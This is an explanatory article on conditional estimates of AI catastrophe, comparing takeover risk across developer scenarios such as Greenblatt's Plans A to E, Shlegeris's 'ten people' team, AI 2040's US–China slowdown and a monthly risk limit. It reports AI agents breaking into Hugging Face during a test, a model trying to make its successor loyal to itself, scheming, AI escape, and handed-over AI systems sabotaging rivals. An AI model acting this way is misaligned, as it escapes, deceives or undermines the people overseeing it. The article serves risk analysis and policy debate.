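# How estimates of AI catastrophe depend on who builds advanced AI, how fast, and with what safeguards

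## What a conditional estimate of catastrophe says

A conditional estimate of AI catastrophe is the probability that advanced AI leads to disaster given a stated situation, such as several companies racing each other or one careful developer having a year to spare. The better-known estimate, which AI researchers call p(doom), has no such condition. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, explains p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.

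The term reached a mass audience in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He accused it and his former employer OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity. Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and his post drew more than 115 million views. Then Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and still works there, wrote that Coxon was right and that he himself put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for alignment of a superintelligence, which means making it pursue what its developers intend. Hubinger was speaking for himself and not for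 the company, as Financial Express pointed out in *‘AI could kill all humans’*, and he rated the risk from present models as low.

Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist and Nobel laureate, told the BBC that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be very foolish to assume 1%. In the same interview, which NDTV covered in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that stating a probability implies expertise, when nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, complained that Hinton's number is not based on science or research. Hinton replied, according to DoNews in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋：AI灭绝人类的概率，是10%到20%*, that he gives a number to convey that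 the risk is serious, and that nobody would get into a car with a 10% chance of rolling over.

Others question the motive. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calling the arguments science fiction that helps the labs recruit. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) replies that researchers without ties to the big companies worry just as much.

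Most of this argument was about whether 10% is too high, too low or meaningless. Even someone who accepts the figure cannot tell from it whether a slowdown would reduce the risk to 9% or to 1%. Hubinger's number combines judgments about whether anyone builds superintelligence within ten years, whether the labs slow down, whether governments step in and whether the technical work succeeds. Coxon's complaint was about the developers' conduct, which a single number cannot show separately from the other factors.

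Some of the gravest warnings are conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that same week, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of superintelligence if people build it "without more robust alignment", and that most people could then die (Axios, *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*). In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned of extinction for many years, hold that extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's techniques and understanding. Neither statement is a forecast that superintelligence will be built under those conditions.

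### Event, time window, condition

Estimates of catastrophe can be compared only if each one states the event, the time window and the condition. Few public estimates state all three, but a chart in Scribner's article does. It gives 21.5% as experts' estimate of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030, on the current business path.

The word "catastrophe" in these estimates covers several different events. Extinction means that every human dies. AI takeover means that AI systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, whether or not people die. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses the ability to decide its own future. This could happen through AI takeover, or through people handing over decisions one at a time, a process that David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit on AI's societal risks, describes in the Los Angeles Times' *Is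 there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Power concentration means that a few people use advanced AI to seize or keep control of a state or the world. It does not count as AI takeover, because humans stay in charge. A terrorist who uses an obedient AI to design a virus may also cause a catastrophe, without any misalignment.

Sources define catastrophe differently. The survey question that Alexander cites covers extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The Forecasting Research Institute, which polls experts and practised forecasters, asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people, according to insider.gr's *Bloomberg* report. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a phrase that could cover many outcomes. One person's estimate can range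 from nearly zero to substantial depending on the event. The newsletter Interconnects describes the chance of complete extinction as too low to be worth discussing, but the odds of AI-caused disasters, such as attacks on critical infrastructure, as well worth debating.

Hinton's estimates over the years cover different outcomes and time periods. Bensinger and colleagues quote him at 10% for AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and, in a quotation from April 2024, at more than 50% for "the existential threat", with no time window. In 2025, TechSpot reported that he gave 10 to 20% for AI eventually taking control away from humans, which would not necessarily involve any deaths. Later that year, *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) attributed the same 10 to 20% to him for extinction within three decades. By September 2026 he was endorsing 10% for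 extinction within one decade. Some of the variation probably reflects a real change of view and some comes from the change of question, but readers cannot tell which from the headline numbers alone.

Time windows are just as easy to misstate. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes him correctly but then restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance of destruction by 2030. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4 percentage points would fall before the end of 2030, so the restatement more than doubles the implied risk for that period.

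### Conditional probability and the overall figure

The probability of a catastrophe C given a situation D, written $P(C \mid D)$, is the share of the futures containing D in which C also happens:

$$P(C \mid D) = \frac{P(C \text{ and } D)}{P(D)}$$

To get from conditional estimates to an overall one, list situations that cannot overlap and that cover every possibility, multiply the risk in each by the chance of that situation, and add up. Mathematicians call this the law of total probability. Suppose there are only two possible futures, a careful project and a race. The numbers are invented: a 20% chance of the careful project, with a 10% risk of catastrophe, and an 80% chance of the race, with a 50% risk. Then

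$$P(C) = 0.2 \times 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.40 = 0.42$$

The overall risk is 42%, and nearly all of it comes from the race. Two more invented forecasters show how little the total reveals.

| Forecaster | Chance of careful project | Risk if careful | Risk if race | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 10% | 50% | 42% |
| Expects politics to work | 90% | 10% | 50% | 14% |
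| Thinks conduct is irrelevant | 20% | 42% | 42% | 42% |

The forecasters at 42% and 14% in the first two rows agree on how dangerous AI is in each situation, but disagree about the politics that determine how likely each situation is. The two forecasters at 42% agree on the overall risk, but not on anything that would help a government choose a policy. Raising the chance of a careful project from 20% to 50% cuts the overall risk to 30% under the top row's numbers but leaves it unchanged under the bottom row's.

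A commenter on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* suggests that some optimistic estimates already factor in an expectation that governments will ban or seriously curb the technology. If so, citing those estimates as a reason for governments to do nothing is a mistake. Similarly, the forecaster at 14% would move to 50% on learning that the careful project had been ruled out.

Most practical questions are about the difference between two conditional estimates. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, defines his event as extinction and reckons that if mathematicians could lower its probability by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. That sum does not require anybody to know whether the total is 2% or 40%. It does require them to know the effect of the mathematicians' work, which may be no easier. (Gowers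 also reports that Jacob Tsimerman, the Fields medallist who is organising that work, expects a treaty to slow AI development to have a far bigger effect.)

The risk given that a project is careful can differ from the risk if someone made the project careful. In another invented example, alignment is hard in half of all possible futures and easy in the other half. Governments require care only after a frightening accident, and such accidents happen only in two fifths of the hard futures. In the hard futures, the risk is 80% if developers race and 40% if they take care. In the easy futures, developers always race, and the risk is 10%. The risk given care is then 40%, while the risk given a race, averaged over hard and easy futures, is about 36%. Care looks slightly harmful, although it halves the risk wherever governments require it. An estimate meant to guide policy therefore has to hold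 the difficulty of alignment fixed and vary only what developers do.

### What distinguishes one developer from another

"Careful project" and "race" are crude labels. The developer condition, which is the situation an estimate is conditional on, has several parts, and one can change without the others.

- The number of builders. There may be one project, a handful of companies in one country, or companies and states in several. Each additional builder is one more party that can decide to go ahead when the rest would rather wait.
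- Lead time, meaning how long the front-runner could delay before a rival catches up. A developer that is a year ahead can spend some of that year on tests. With a lead of two weeks it cannot, however conscientious its staff are.
- Effort on safety: how much of its staff, computing power and management attention a developer gives to the problem. A long lead is worth little to a company that spends all of it on making models more capable.
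- Willingness to stop when the evidence looks bad, at the cost of revenue and position. Interconnects expects financial pressure to wear down OpenAI's recent caution, so past pauses may be a poor guide to this.
- Who can check. A developer may grade its own work, or it may let in outsiders who can report what they find. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to admit independent evaluators with employee-like access, following a proposal by Amodei; Common Dreams quotes both men. California's governor signed bills that week which create a framework for independent verification organisations and a registry of AI auditors, according to the Los Angeles Times. Without outside checks, rivals and governments have to take a developer's word on effort and willingness to stop.

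Once there are safety rules, a developer can also be a rogue lab, meaning one that ignores, or hides from, rules that others accept. It could be a company that moves abroad or a secret state programme. The term doesn't apply in a free-for-all, where there are no rules to break. "Rogue AI" is a separate term, used by newspapers for a system that acts against its own developer. In July 2026, during an internal test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Those agents were rogue AI in that sense, but the incident does not make OpenAI a rogue lab.

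Rushing development raises the risk because it takes time to find out whether a system has dangerous goals and to repair it, and a developer in a hurry skips some of that work or does it after the system is already running. Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything* explains that Anthropic froze and overhauled part of its training infrastructure after discovering that its checks could not keep up with the rate at which it was creating new training environments. Rivalry makes it hard to slow down, because a lab that does so alone bears all the disadvantages and may only let someone less careful take the lead. In The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon says researchers see the hazards clearly and carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He is more hopeful about deals among American labs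 than about preventing a global race, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why Did Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resign?* Competition could in principle reduce the risk if customers and regulators rewarded the safest lab, and Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top" of that kind. In September Amodei wrote that this was no longer enough, and that the labs would have to slow the pace at which they improve their models.

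## Estimates by the effort and lead time of the developer

Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get useful work out of AI systems that may not be trustworthy. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) considers five scenarios that differ in political will, meaning how much governments and companies are prepared to give up to avoid an AI takeover. He judges the risk of takeover to be 7% in the scenario with the most political will, Plan A, and 75% in the one with the least, Plan E.

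"Plan" is a slightly confusing word here because it covers both a situation and the best thing to do in it. Nobody prefers Plan D to Plan A. People end up in Plan D because there isn't the will for anything better.

### From ten years of lead time to none

In Plan A, strong international cooperation among governments gives developers about ten years, with heavy investment in safety and a slow, controlled takeoff. Takeoff is the period from AI that automates programming for AI research to AI that surpasses the best human experts in every field. Researchers who find a dangerous flaw in one generation of systems have time to repair it and check the repair before anyone builds the next. They can also wait to hand important decisions to AI systems until they have good evidence that the systems can be trusted with them.

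A decade even leaves room for exotic alternatives such as whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human mind on a computer so that minds derived from humans can keep pace with AI. Greenblatt discusses it in an alignment roadmap he wrote with Thomas Larsen, which another writer condensed in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*. The guess there, made with very low confidence, is that emulation would take three to five years of work after fairly powerful AI arrives and cost perhaps trillions of dollars.

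In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time for focused safety work. Rivals keep developing AI, so the lead runs out whether or not the work is finished. Brain emulation looks very hard to achieve in that time. But a government can lengthen its lead in ways that a company can't, for example by sabotaging rival projects or by using AI systems that are still under human control to gain a military advantage. Either approach could postpone the moment when humans have to rely on the AI's judgment, but could also start a war.

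In Plan C, the leading company has no such help from the state. It is two to nine months ahead and uses that lead to work on misalignment. It then quickly hands the work over to AI systems, in what Greenblatt expects to be a potentially "janky" way.

In Plan D, the company as a whole has little interest in the problem. A small internal team with limited computing power tries to get as much safety research as possible out of the company's AI systems and to prepare a handover that is at least plausibly safe. The team has no say over how soon the company trains more capable systems.

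In Plan E, almost nobody is making a dedicated effort. Nobody prepares a handover, and decisions pass to AI systems because people use them for more and more tasks. Greenblatt recommends working on political will in this case, in effect to move the situation out of Plan E.

### Handing the work over

These estimates depend heavily on the handover, because in Plans C and D humans expect to make AI systems trustworthy enough to solve the rest of alignment for them. Greenblatt describes the handover in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. After a full handover, AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, deal with outside threats and make the strategic decisions. Humans should still decide long-run questions, such as how Earth is governed.

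Greenblatt gives two reasons for handing control to AI, though this sounds like what everyone worried about AI is trying to avoid. He argues that refusing becomes less competitive as systems improve, and that beyond some level of capability humans can't keep control anyway. He would much rather have more time. He thinks a rushed handover poses huge risks but is probably still the best option for a developer that has run out of alternatives.

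The first systems to take over can be imperfectly aligned, as long as they are aligned, wise and competent enough that each generation they build is better than the last in all three respects. Greenblatt calls this condition a "Basin of Good Deference". He is fairly confident that something like it exists but much less sure how hard it is to reach. Systems that fall short of it could build successors worse than themselves, too quickly for people to intervene.

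He would hand the job over to AI systems that are little more capable than it requires. Weaker systems are less likely to scheme (pretend to cooperate while secretly pursuing their own goals), and people can check their work more easily. Even these systems might run more than 30 times faster than humans.

A developer therefore has to split its lead time between humans, who first make the AI systems trustworthy, and the systems, which then align their successors before a careless rival catches up. Greenblatt tentatively estimates that, after a good start, the systems have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate amount of lead time, such as one month. A Plan C company two months ahead would then have one month left for all of its own preparation, and a company nine months ahead would have eight. The systems might gain more time by negotiating with foreign rivals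 or sabotaging them. Nobody will know in advance how much time the systems need, so the developer will have to guess how to divide its lead.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarizes a plan for a responsible company with a lead of one to twelve months. By default, the company keeps improving its models until they are capable enough, once adjusted and aligned, to automate both AI research and safety research. It then stops making them more capable and uses most of its lead for safety work. Pausing this late makes each month of safety work more productive because the AI systems can help more, but the company has to run riskier systems before the pause. After the handover, the AI systems still have to deal with competitors. They can outrace the competitors, slow them down through regulation or sabotage, or give them an alignment method that takes so little time and effort that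 even a lab in a hurry will use it.

Greenblatt and Larsen don't expect companies to behave this well. They expect companies to push past the sensible stopping point without ever deliberately deciding to hand over control. Humans would nominally stay in charge but become too slow to follow what is going on. The roadmap also considers "self immolation", in which the leading developer stops altogether, lets itself be overtaken and gives its safety research to whoever goes ahead. Chief executives will probably refuse to do this.

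### Ten people on the inside

Plan D depends on what a few employees can do inside a company that doesn't much care. Greenblatt's colleague Buck Shlegeris had already described such a company some months earlier. Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, starts from four degrees of caution:

- A developer that insists on a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Shlegeris takes this to mean a chance of less than 1% that the AI escapes in its first year of deployment, and less than 5% if it is trying pretty hard to get round the safeguards.
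- A reasonable developer in a huge rush, which can't take the same care.
- A rushed developer that is also incompetent at safety and unwilling to put much effort into it.
- A developer in a war for survival, to which an AI takeover seems no worse than the enemy's victory.

He doubts that any developer can keep to the first standard while competing with others. The ten people work for the third kind of developer, a company that occasionally talks about AI risk but doesn't take misalignment very seriously, and perhaps takes scheming least seriously of all. The company is a startup that lets people decide how to do their own work, so the ten have some freedom. But they have little influence, and the company will keep them only while that is easier than firing them.

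This limits what they can do. Their measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. They also can't slow down other teams, because the company will drop any safeguard that does. Their measures can be complicated if only their own group has to deal with the complexity. Within those limits, they can collect concrete evidence of danger, make it harder for the AI to escape, and try to produce a model that they would be reasonably comfortable deferring to.

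Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people at a careless company could substantially reduce the risk from it, though he doesn't put a number on the reduction. Safety priorities depend on whether that company is ahead. If it is the clear leader, the responsible companies behind it may do more good by developing safety methods it can adopt than by perfecting their own. If it is one of several companies at about the same level, the ten should concentrate on stopping their employer from causing a disaster, since people at other companies can do the research that benefits everyone.

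Several commenters thought he was too optimistic. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, objected that nearly every useful measure makes someone's work harder, because production systems are complicated and even asking another team for information takes up that team's time. One reply was that Shah was generalising too much from Google, and that the ten would mostly work on the company's internal use of AI, not its products. Shah accepted one example, reviewing afterwards what AI systems had done inside the company, which would disturb some people but probably not many.

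They also disagreed about the team's 3% share of computing. Ten people among a thousand researchers are 1% of the staff, and Shah would lower the share to about 0.3%, because he expected the company to think their work less useful than everyone else's. The reply was evidently Greenblatt's, since its writer had persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure. He argued that the team could get more than its share by headcount because some requests are easy to justify on several grounds. A company might want to monitor its internal AI use anyway, for example, or might like a model tuned to give good forecasts and advice. Shah wasn't convinced, but he didn't think the difference mattered much, because he believed that a team could do useful safety work with 0.3%. Another commenter pointed out that 3% of a leading lab's computing budget is a lot of money, and asked whether a careless company would spend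 it on a subject it didn't care about.

Shah added that ten safety researchers picked at random would probably not accomplish much, and the reply conceded that some of the ten would need unusual hustle and political skill. Other commenters worried that the company might keep its teams isolated from one another, or learn to avoid hiring people who worry about misalignment. It might also block the publication of any evidence of risk. If AI automates enough of the work, a handful of trusted people could run the most dangerous project without the ten knowing. Each of these problems seems small on its own, but a company with all of them would be in Plan E, regardless of its formal structure.

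### Is it right to concentrate on Plans C and D?

Greenblatt concludes that effort should go mainly into advancing Plans C and D, which makes the staff and leaders of AI companies especially important. One can test this with arithmetic. The overall risk adds up over the five levels as it did for the careful project and the race. If level $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and carries a takeover risk $r_i$, the gain from moving up one level, weighted by the chance of being there in the first place, is

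$$G_i = p_i \,(r_i - r_{i-1})$$

where $r_{i-1}$ is the risk one level up. The formula assumes that a company pushed up from Plan D to Plan C would face the same risk as one that was in Plan C anyway, which may not be true.

Greenblatt's figures for the middle levels come from 2026, when he and five others wrote AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario with its own, different Plan A that delays superintelligence to 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's summary of the scenario and its supplements, gives Greenblatt's estimates of takeover risk as about 20% in Plan C and 45% in Plan D, and his probability of Plan D as 28%. The plans are defined slightly differently than in 2025. For instance, a Plan C lab has to slow down for at least a month.

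The other entries in the table, marked with an asterisk, are assumptions, not Greenblatt's estimates. The risk in Plan B is halfway between the risks in A and C. The chances of A, B and C are the midpoints of the ranges that Hamamoto reports for five of the scenario's authors, including Greenblatt. Plan C includes a version that adds domestic regulation. Plan E gets the remaining 20%.

| Level | Lead time | Takeover risk | Chance of this level | Contribution to overall risk (points) | Gain from moving up one level (points) |
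|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: governments together | about 10 years | 7% | 9%* | 0.6 | none |
| B: US government | 1–3 years | 13.5%* | 11.5%* | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| C: leading company | 2–9 months | 20% | 31.5%* | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| D: small internal team | none that it controls | 45% | 28% | 12.6 | 7.0 |
| E: almost nobody | none | 75% | 20%* | 15.0 | 6.0 |

The overall risk is about 36%, and Plans D and E account for more than three quarters of it. Turning a Plan D company into a Plan C company would reduce the risk most, by 7 points. Turning Plan E into Plan D would reduce it by 6 points, and could require little more than getting ten serious people into a company that has none. Improving on Plan C would reduce the risk much less.

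The least reliable number in this calculation is the 20% for Plan E, because it also has to cover futures that fit none of the five levels, such as a complete halt. If Plan E's true probability is above about 23%, moving out of Plan E becomes the most valuable step. The low value of moving from Plan C to Plan B is more certain. Even if Plan B were as safe as Plan A, and Plan C had the highest probability any author gives it (45%, including the regulated version), that step would be worth just under 6 points.

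The disagreement over the ten people's computing budget also affects which plan Shlegeris's company falls under. In the 2026 definitions, the boundary between Plans D and E is 1% of resources spent on safety. The company is in Plan D with Greenblatt's 3% of computing power, but would fall into Plan E with Shah's 0.3%, if computing power is the right measure. Takeover risk differs by 30 percentage points between the two plans.

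"Advancing" Plans C and D could also mean making them go better without moving developers to another level. A new technique that removed a tenth of the risk at every level would remove about 1.3 points in Plan D, 0.6 in Plan C, and less than 0.2 in Plans A and B. It would remove 1.5 points in Plan E, but hardly anyone would be there to apply it. So Greenblatt's advice seems sound for people who develop safety methods, and they should work on methods that a small team can use on a small budget.

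The case for working inside companies is weaker for people who might influence governments, because an international agreement can move the world to Plan A from any other level. On the table's numbers, raising the chance of Plan A by one percentage point, while lowering the chances of the other levels proportionally, reduces the overall risk by 0.32 points. Shifting one percentage point from Plan D to Plan C reduces it by 0.25. Work inside companies therefore reduces risk more only if the same effort shifts more than about 1.3 times as much probability. That is plausible for a machine learning researcher with friends at the labs, but much less so for a diplomat or a senator's adviser.

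Greenblatt's co-authors disagree with him about where on the scale the risk falls most steeply. In their roadmap, Greenblatt and Larsen warn that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, which is hard to reconcile with Greenblatt's estimate of 20%. According to Hamamoto, Larsen puts the risk in Plan C at roughly 70%. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, gives the same figure for Plan C, and he puts the risk in Plan D at 90% and the chance of Plan D at 30%. By his figures, moving from D to C would reduce the overall risk by 6 points, close to Greenblatt's 7. But AI 2040's estimates for its own Plan A run from 19% to 30%, which is at least 40 points below Kokotajlo's figure for Plan C and almost no improvement on Greenblatt's. In Kokotajlo's view, a company that spends its whole lead on safety will probably still lose control, and most of the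 available reduction in risk has to come from governments.

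## Estimates for a full-speed race, national safety rules and a US–China deal

If most of the reduction in risk has to come from governments, as Kokotajlo thinks, it matters whether one government can achieve it alone. His group, the AI Futures Project, has published estimates for US action with and without China's cooperation. *AI 2040*, published on 9 July 2026, describes a deal in which the two countries slow down together. On 5 August the group followed it with rules that the United States could impose on its own companies without waiting for China. The estimates are the group's judgments, and nearly all of them are probabilities of an AI takeover.

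### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which took most of a week to write, followed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. The paper describes several options. The government could order a temporary pause in improving frontier models. It could require companies to spend most of their computing power, say 70%, on serving customers and another 25% on safety research that they must publish. Or it could let companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.

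The fourth option is to limit the risk itself, and the paper rates it the best one if the government could run it competently. Several independent assessors would get the same access to each frontier company as its employees have. Each assessor would estimate the probability that the company's work over a coming period leads to an existential catastrophe. The government would average the estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a limit. The estimates have to come in advance because an existential catastrophe is irreversible, which leaves no chance to learn from it and try again.

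The assessors would also have to agree on when a takeover has happened. A late sign, such as more than a billion deaths, is hard to dispute but may come long after governments have lost the power to intervene. Early signs, such as a chief executive no longer being able to switch off the company's own data centres, are more useful but vaguer.

The worked example has three frontier companies and a takeoff that lasts 18 months at full speed. The assessors put the risk of irreversible AI takeover at 75% if the companies race through it, and at around 40% if the limit is in force and the United States stays ahead of China. The authors convert the 40% into a limit of roughly 1% per company per month. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, so the chance of at least one takeover is

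$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{3 \times 18} = 1 - 0.99^{54} \approx 0.42$$

By the same arithmetic, a 75% risk means about 2.5% per company per month, so the rules would have to cut each company's monthly risk by about 60%.

There is a problem with this sum. Eighteen months is how long the takeoff lasts at full speed, and the rules are supposed to make it longer. If they stretched it to 30 months, three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would accumulate a total risk of about 60%. To keep the total at 40%, the average would have to fall to just under 0.6%. A monthly limit therefore says little about the total unless the government also knows how many months the takeoff will last. (The authors do expect the early months to be safer than the later ones, and would set the maximum for any single month above the average.)

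Even 1% is a very high risk to permit. The paper compares it with American aviation rules, which allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The 1% limit allows nearly 14,000 times as much risk per hour, for a far worse event. Companies might still struggle to meet it, according to the paper, because AI would be changing so fast.

### Where the 75% and the 40% come from

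Both numbers are "for the sake of example", and neither is derived. But the 75% matches an estimate by Eli Lifland, a member of the group that compared the plans for *AI 2040*. According to Hamamoto, Lifland gives a 25% chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover in Plan D, in which companies race at nearly full speed.

Kokotajlo explains the pessimism about fast takeoffs in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He argues that developers can't rely on tests to expose a scheming system. He also expects them to have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence and redo some of the training, perhaps with a different design, which would take longer than the few months that a race allows.

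As for the 40%, a risk limit gives companies incentives that a plain slowdown doesn't. Suppose a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to itself. Slowing down would help a little, but the company needs to withdraw the model. Under a limit it may have to, because the assessors will raise their risk estimates. A limit would also give companies a reason to agree to use an algorithm that is safer but ten times less efficient. It would slow them down most near the end of the takeoff, when speed is most dangerous and extra time is most useful. Fixed shares of computing power provide most of their extra time earlier, when it is less useful.

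Competition from China keeps the risk from falling further. The authors estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted AI development, so rules in one country can provide at most about a year of extra time. They think the rules would slow China too, since its companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms.

The 40% estimate looks optimistic even by the group's own standards. Lifland's comparison includes a Plan C+, in which domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months, and he puts the risk of takeover under that plan at 55%. His figure is a median over good and bad versions of the policy, whereas the worked example assumes competent assessors and a government that listens to them, neither of which is assured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published a risk report based on access to several companies,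 but it contains no quantitative estimates. Companies would press the assessors for lower numbers, and a government could punish a company it disliked through judgments that nobody could prove were biased. The limit also creates little incentive for alignment research that helps only in the long run.

### The deal in *AI 2040*

The scenario is a recommendation, and its authors don't expect it to happen. In it, superintelligence is on course to arrive in about 2030. In 2029 the American president proposes a joint slowdown and China accepts. Owners of large data centres and their suppliers declare what they have bought and sold, and each country inspects the other's sites. Meanwhile all new training stops. Companies may keep serving customers with existing models, and devices in the data centres verify that they are doing nothing else. By the end of the first year, each side is confident that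 the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most other countries have joined.

Research resumes in 2030, and companies have to publish nearly everything about how they train their models, although customers' conversations stay private. Each government regulates its own companies, and all of them raise the permitted level of capability together, without a single project or a world regulator. Dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders because progress is slow and the methods are public. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries pause development and use those systems, under heavy guard, for alignment research. They begin a careful move to superintelligence in 2040, although the pause could go on indefinitely if alignment were still unsolved.

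Lifland estimates the risk of AI takeover at 28% under *AI 2040*'s Plan A and 75% under Plan D, Hamamoto reports. Takeoff lasts about six years in Plan A, compared with one in Plan D, and researchers put in a million years of safety work, compared with 200. He therefore expects 5,000 times as much research effort to remove less than two thirds of the risk. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

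He gives *AI 2040*'s Plan A a 42% chance of leading to a great future. That leaves a 30% chance that people avoid an AI takeover but end up with a less than great future, such as a dictatorship built on obedient AI.

Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" under the plan at roughly 15%, according to the summary that 80,000 Hours published with the interview. He compares it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. This is lower than any of the authors' estimates of takeover under the plan, which start at 19%, though the 15% and 28% figures measure different things. The estimates can be consistent if some takeovers fall short of total catastrophe, or if he was assuming that governments carry out the plan well.

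The authors don't consider their plan likely. According to 80,000 Hours, they put the chance of Plan A "or something like it" at 5 to 20%. In October, Hamamoto found a range of 3 to 15% across five authors in Lifland's comparison. The looser wording in the 80,000 Hours estimate may explain some of the difference, and the authors were still revising the scenario's supplements in September. Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with Kokotajlo mentioned that he had already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. Neither range gives his estimate separately, so the lower one shouldn't be read as his revision. All five authors think Plan D is the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50%.

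Lifland's numbers allow a rough comparison between working for national rules and working for a deal. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C+ (national rules) reduces the overall risk by 0.2 points, and moving it to Plan A (a deal) reduces it by 0.47. National rules are the better goal only if the same effort would shift more than about 2.3 times as much probability to them as to a deal. If the rules worked as well as they do in the 40% example, 1.3 times as much would be enough.

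That comparison treats national safety rules and a US–China deal as alternatives, but Kokotajlo now thinks the rules could lead to a deal. He wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies before approaching China, because China would take the offer more seriously from a country that had already accepted the burdens of regulation. The rules would also do some good even if negotiations failed or AI progressed faster than expected.

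### Plan S, a longer halt

*AI 2040* also includes a Plan S, for "shut it all down", in which a new president seeks a worldwide moratorium and China agrees. Governments track most AI chips, check that nobody is using them for large training runs, and ban research into better algorithms. Existing models stay in use, and customers can use them about twice as much because companies no longer need the chips for training. By the end of 2030 the agreement covers 99% of the world's AI computing power. Secret projects appear in many places, but AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning and progress is at least ten times slower than before.

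The authors are sympathetic to Plan S, a shutdown, and say it might be better than Plan A. Its great advantage is simplicity. Regulators under Plan A have to judge year after year which systems are safe enough to build, and well-meaning officials who don't understand the technology could get this wrong. Under Plan S they mainly have to keep refusing permission. Kokotajlo also thinks a shutdown may be the only option that protects better against power concentration. Lifland's table has no estimate of takeover risk under Plan S to compare with the 28%.

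They prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so. The race would then resume with less safety research done, because researchers would have had only weaker systems to study. Something like this happened in the group's role-playing games. In about ten of roughly 100 games, players began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average than the others. But in about two of them, governments severely restricted computing power without seeing how companies used it, alignment research made little progress, a new administration removed the restrictions, and misaligned AI took over. Games played by people who already share the group's view of AI are weak evidence of how governments would act, though they show that this failure is easy to imagine in detail.

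The case for Plan S also depends on what people would do with the extra time. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader suggested using it to make people more intelligent, so that a wiser generation could decide whether to build superintelligence. A co-author replied that raising the whole population's intelligence by a large amount was very unlikely within 60 years, even if a ban on AI lasted for a century. The reader suspected that they really disagreed about how hard alignment is. Kokotajlo says he might switch to Plan S if it turned out to be more feasible and more stable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is more pessimistic about alignment, has its own proposal for a halt.

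### Would the two governments agree, and would the deal last?

China is losing the AI race in *AI 2040*, which gives it a good reason to accept the deal. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that an enforced tie favours whoever is behind. China would also share the American fear of losing control of AI, and inspections mean neither side has to trust the other.

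The United States would be harder to persuade than China because it would be giving up a lead. The plans seem to reflect this. In Plans B, C and D, negotiations fail because the Americans won't let China verify what they are doing, and Plan A simply assumes an American president who will. Kokotajlo replies that people in Washington know what is politically possible now but are bad at predicting what will be possible in a few years, after AI has changed things. He cites the Second World War, when the United States and the Soviet Union went from near enemies to constant cooperation while still spying on each other. In the group's games, presidents often change their minds suddenly after an incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre, but usually too late.

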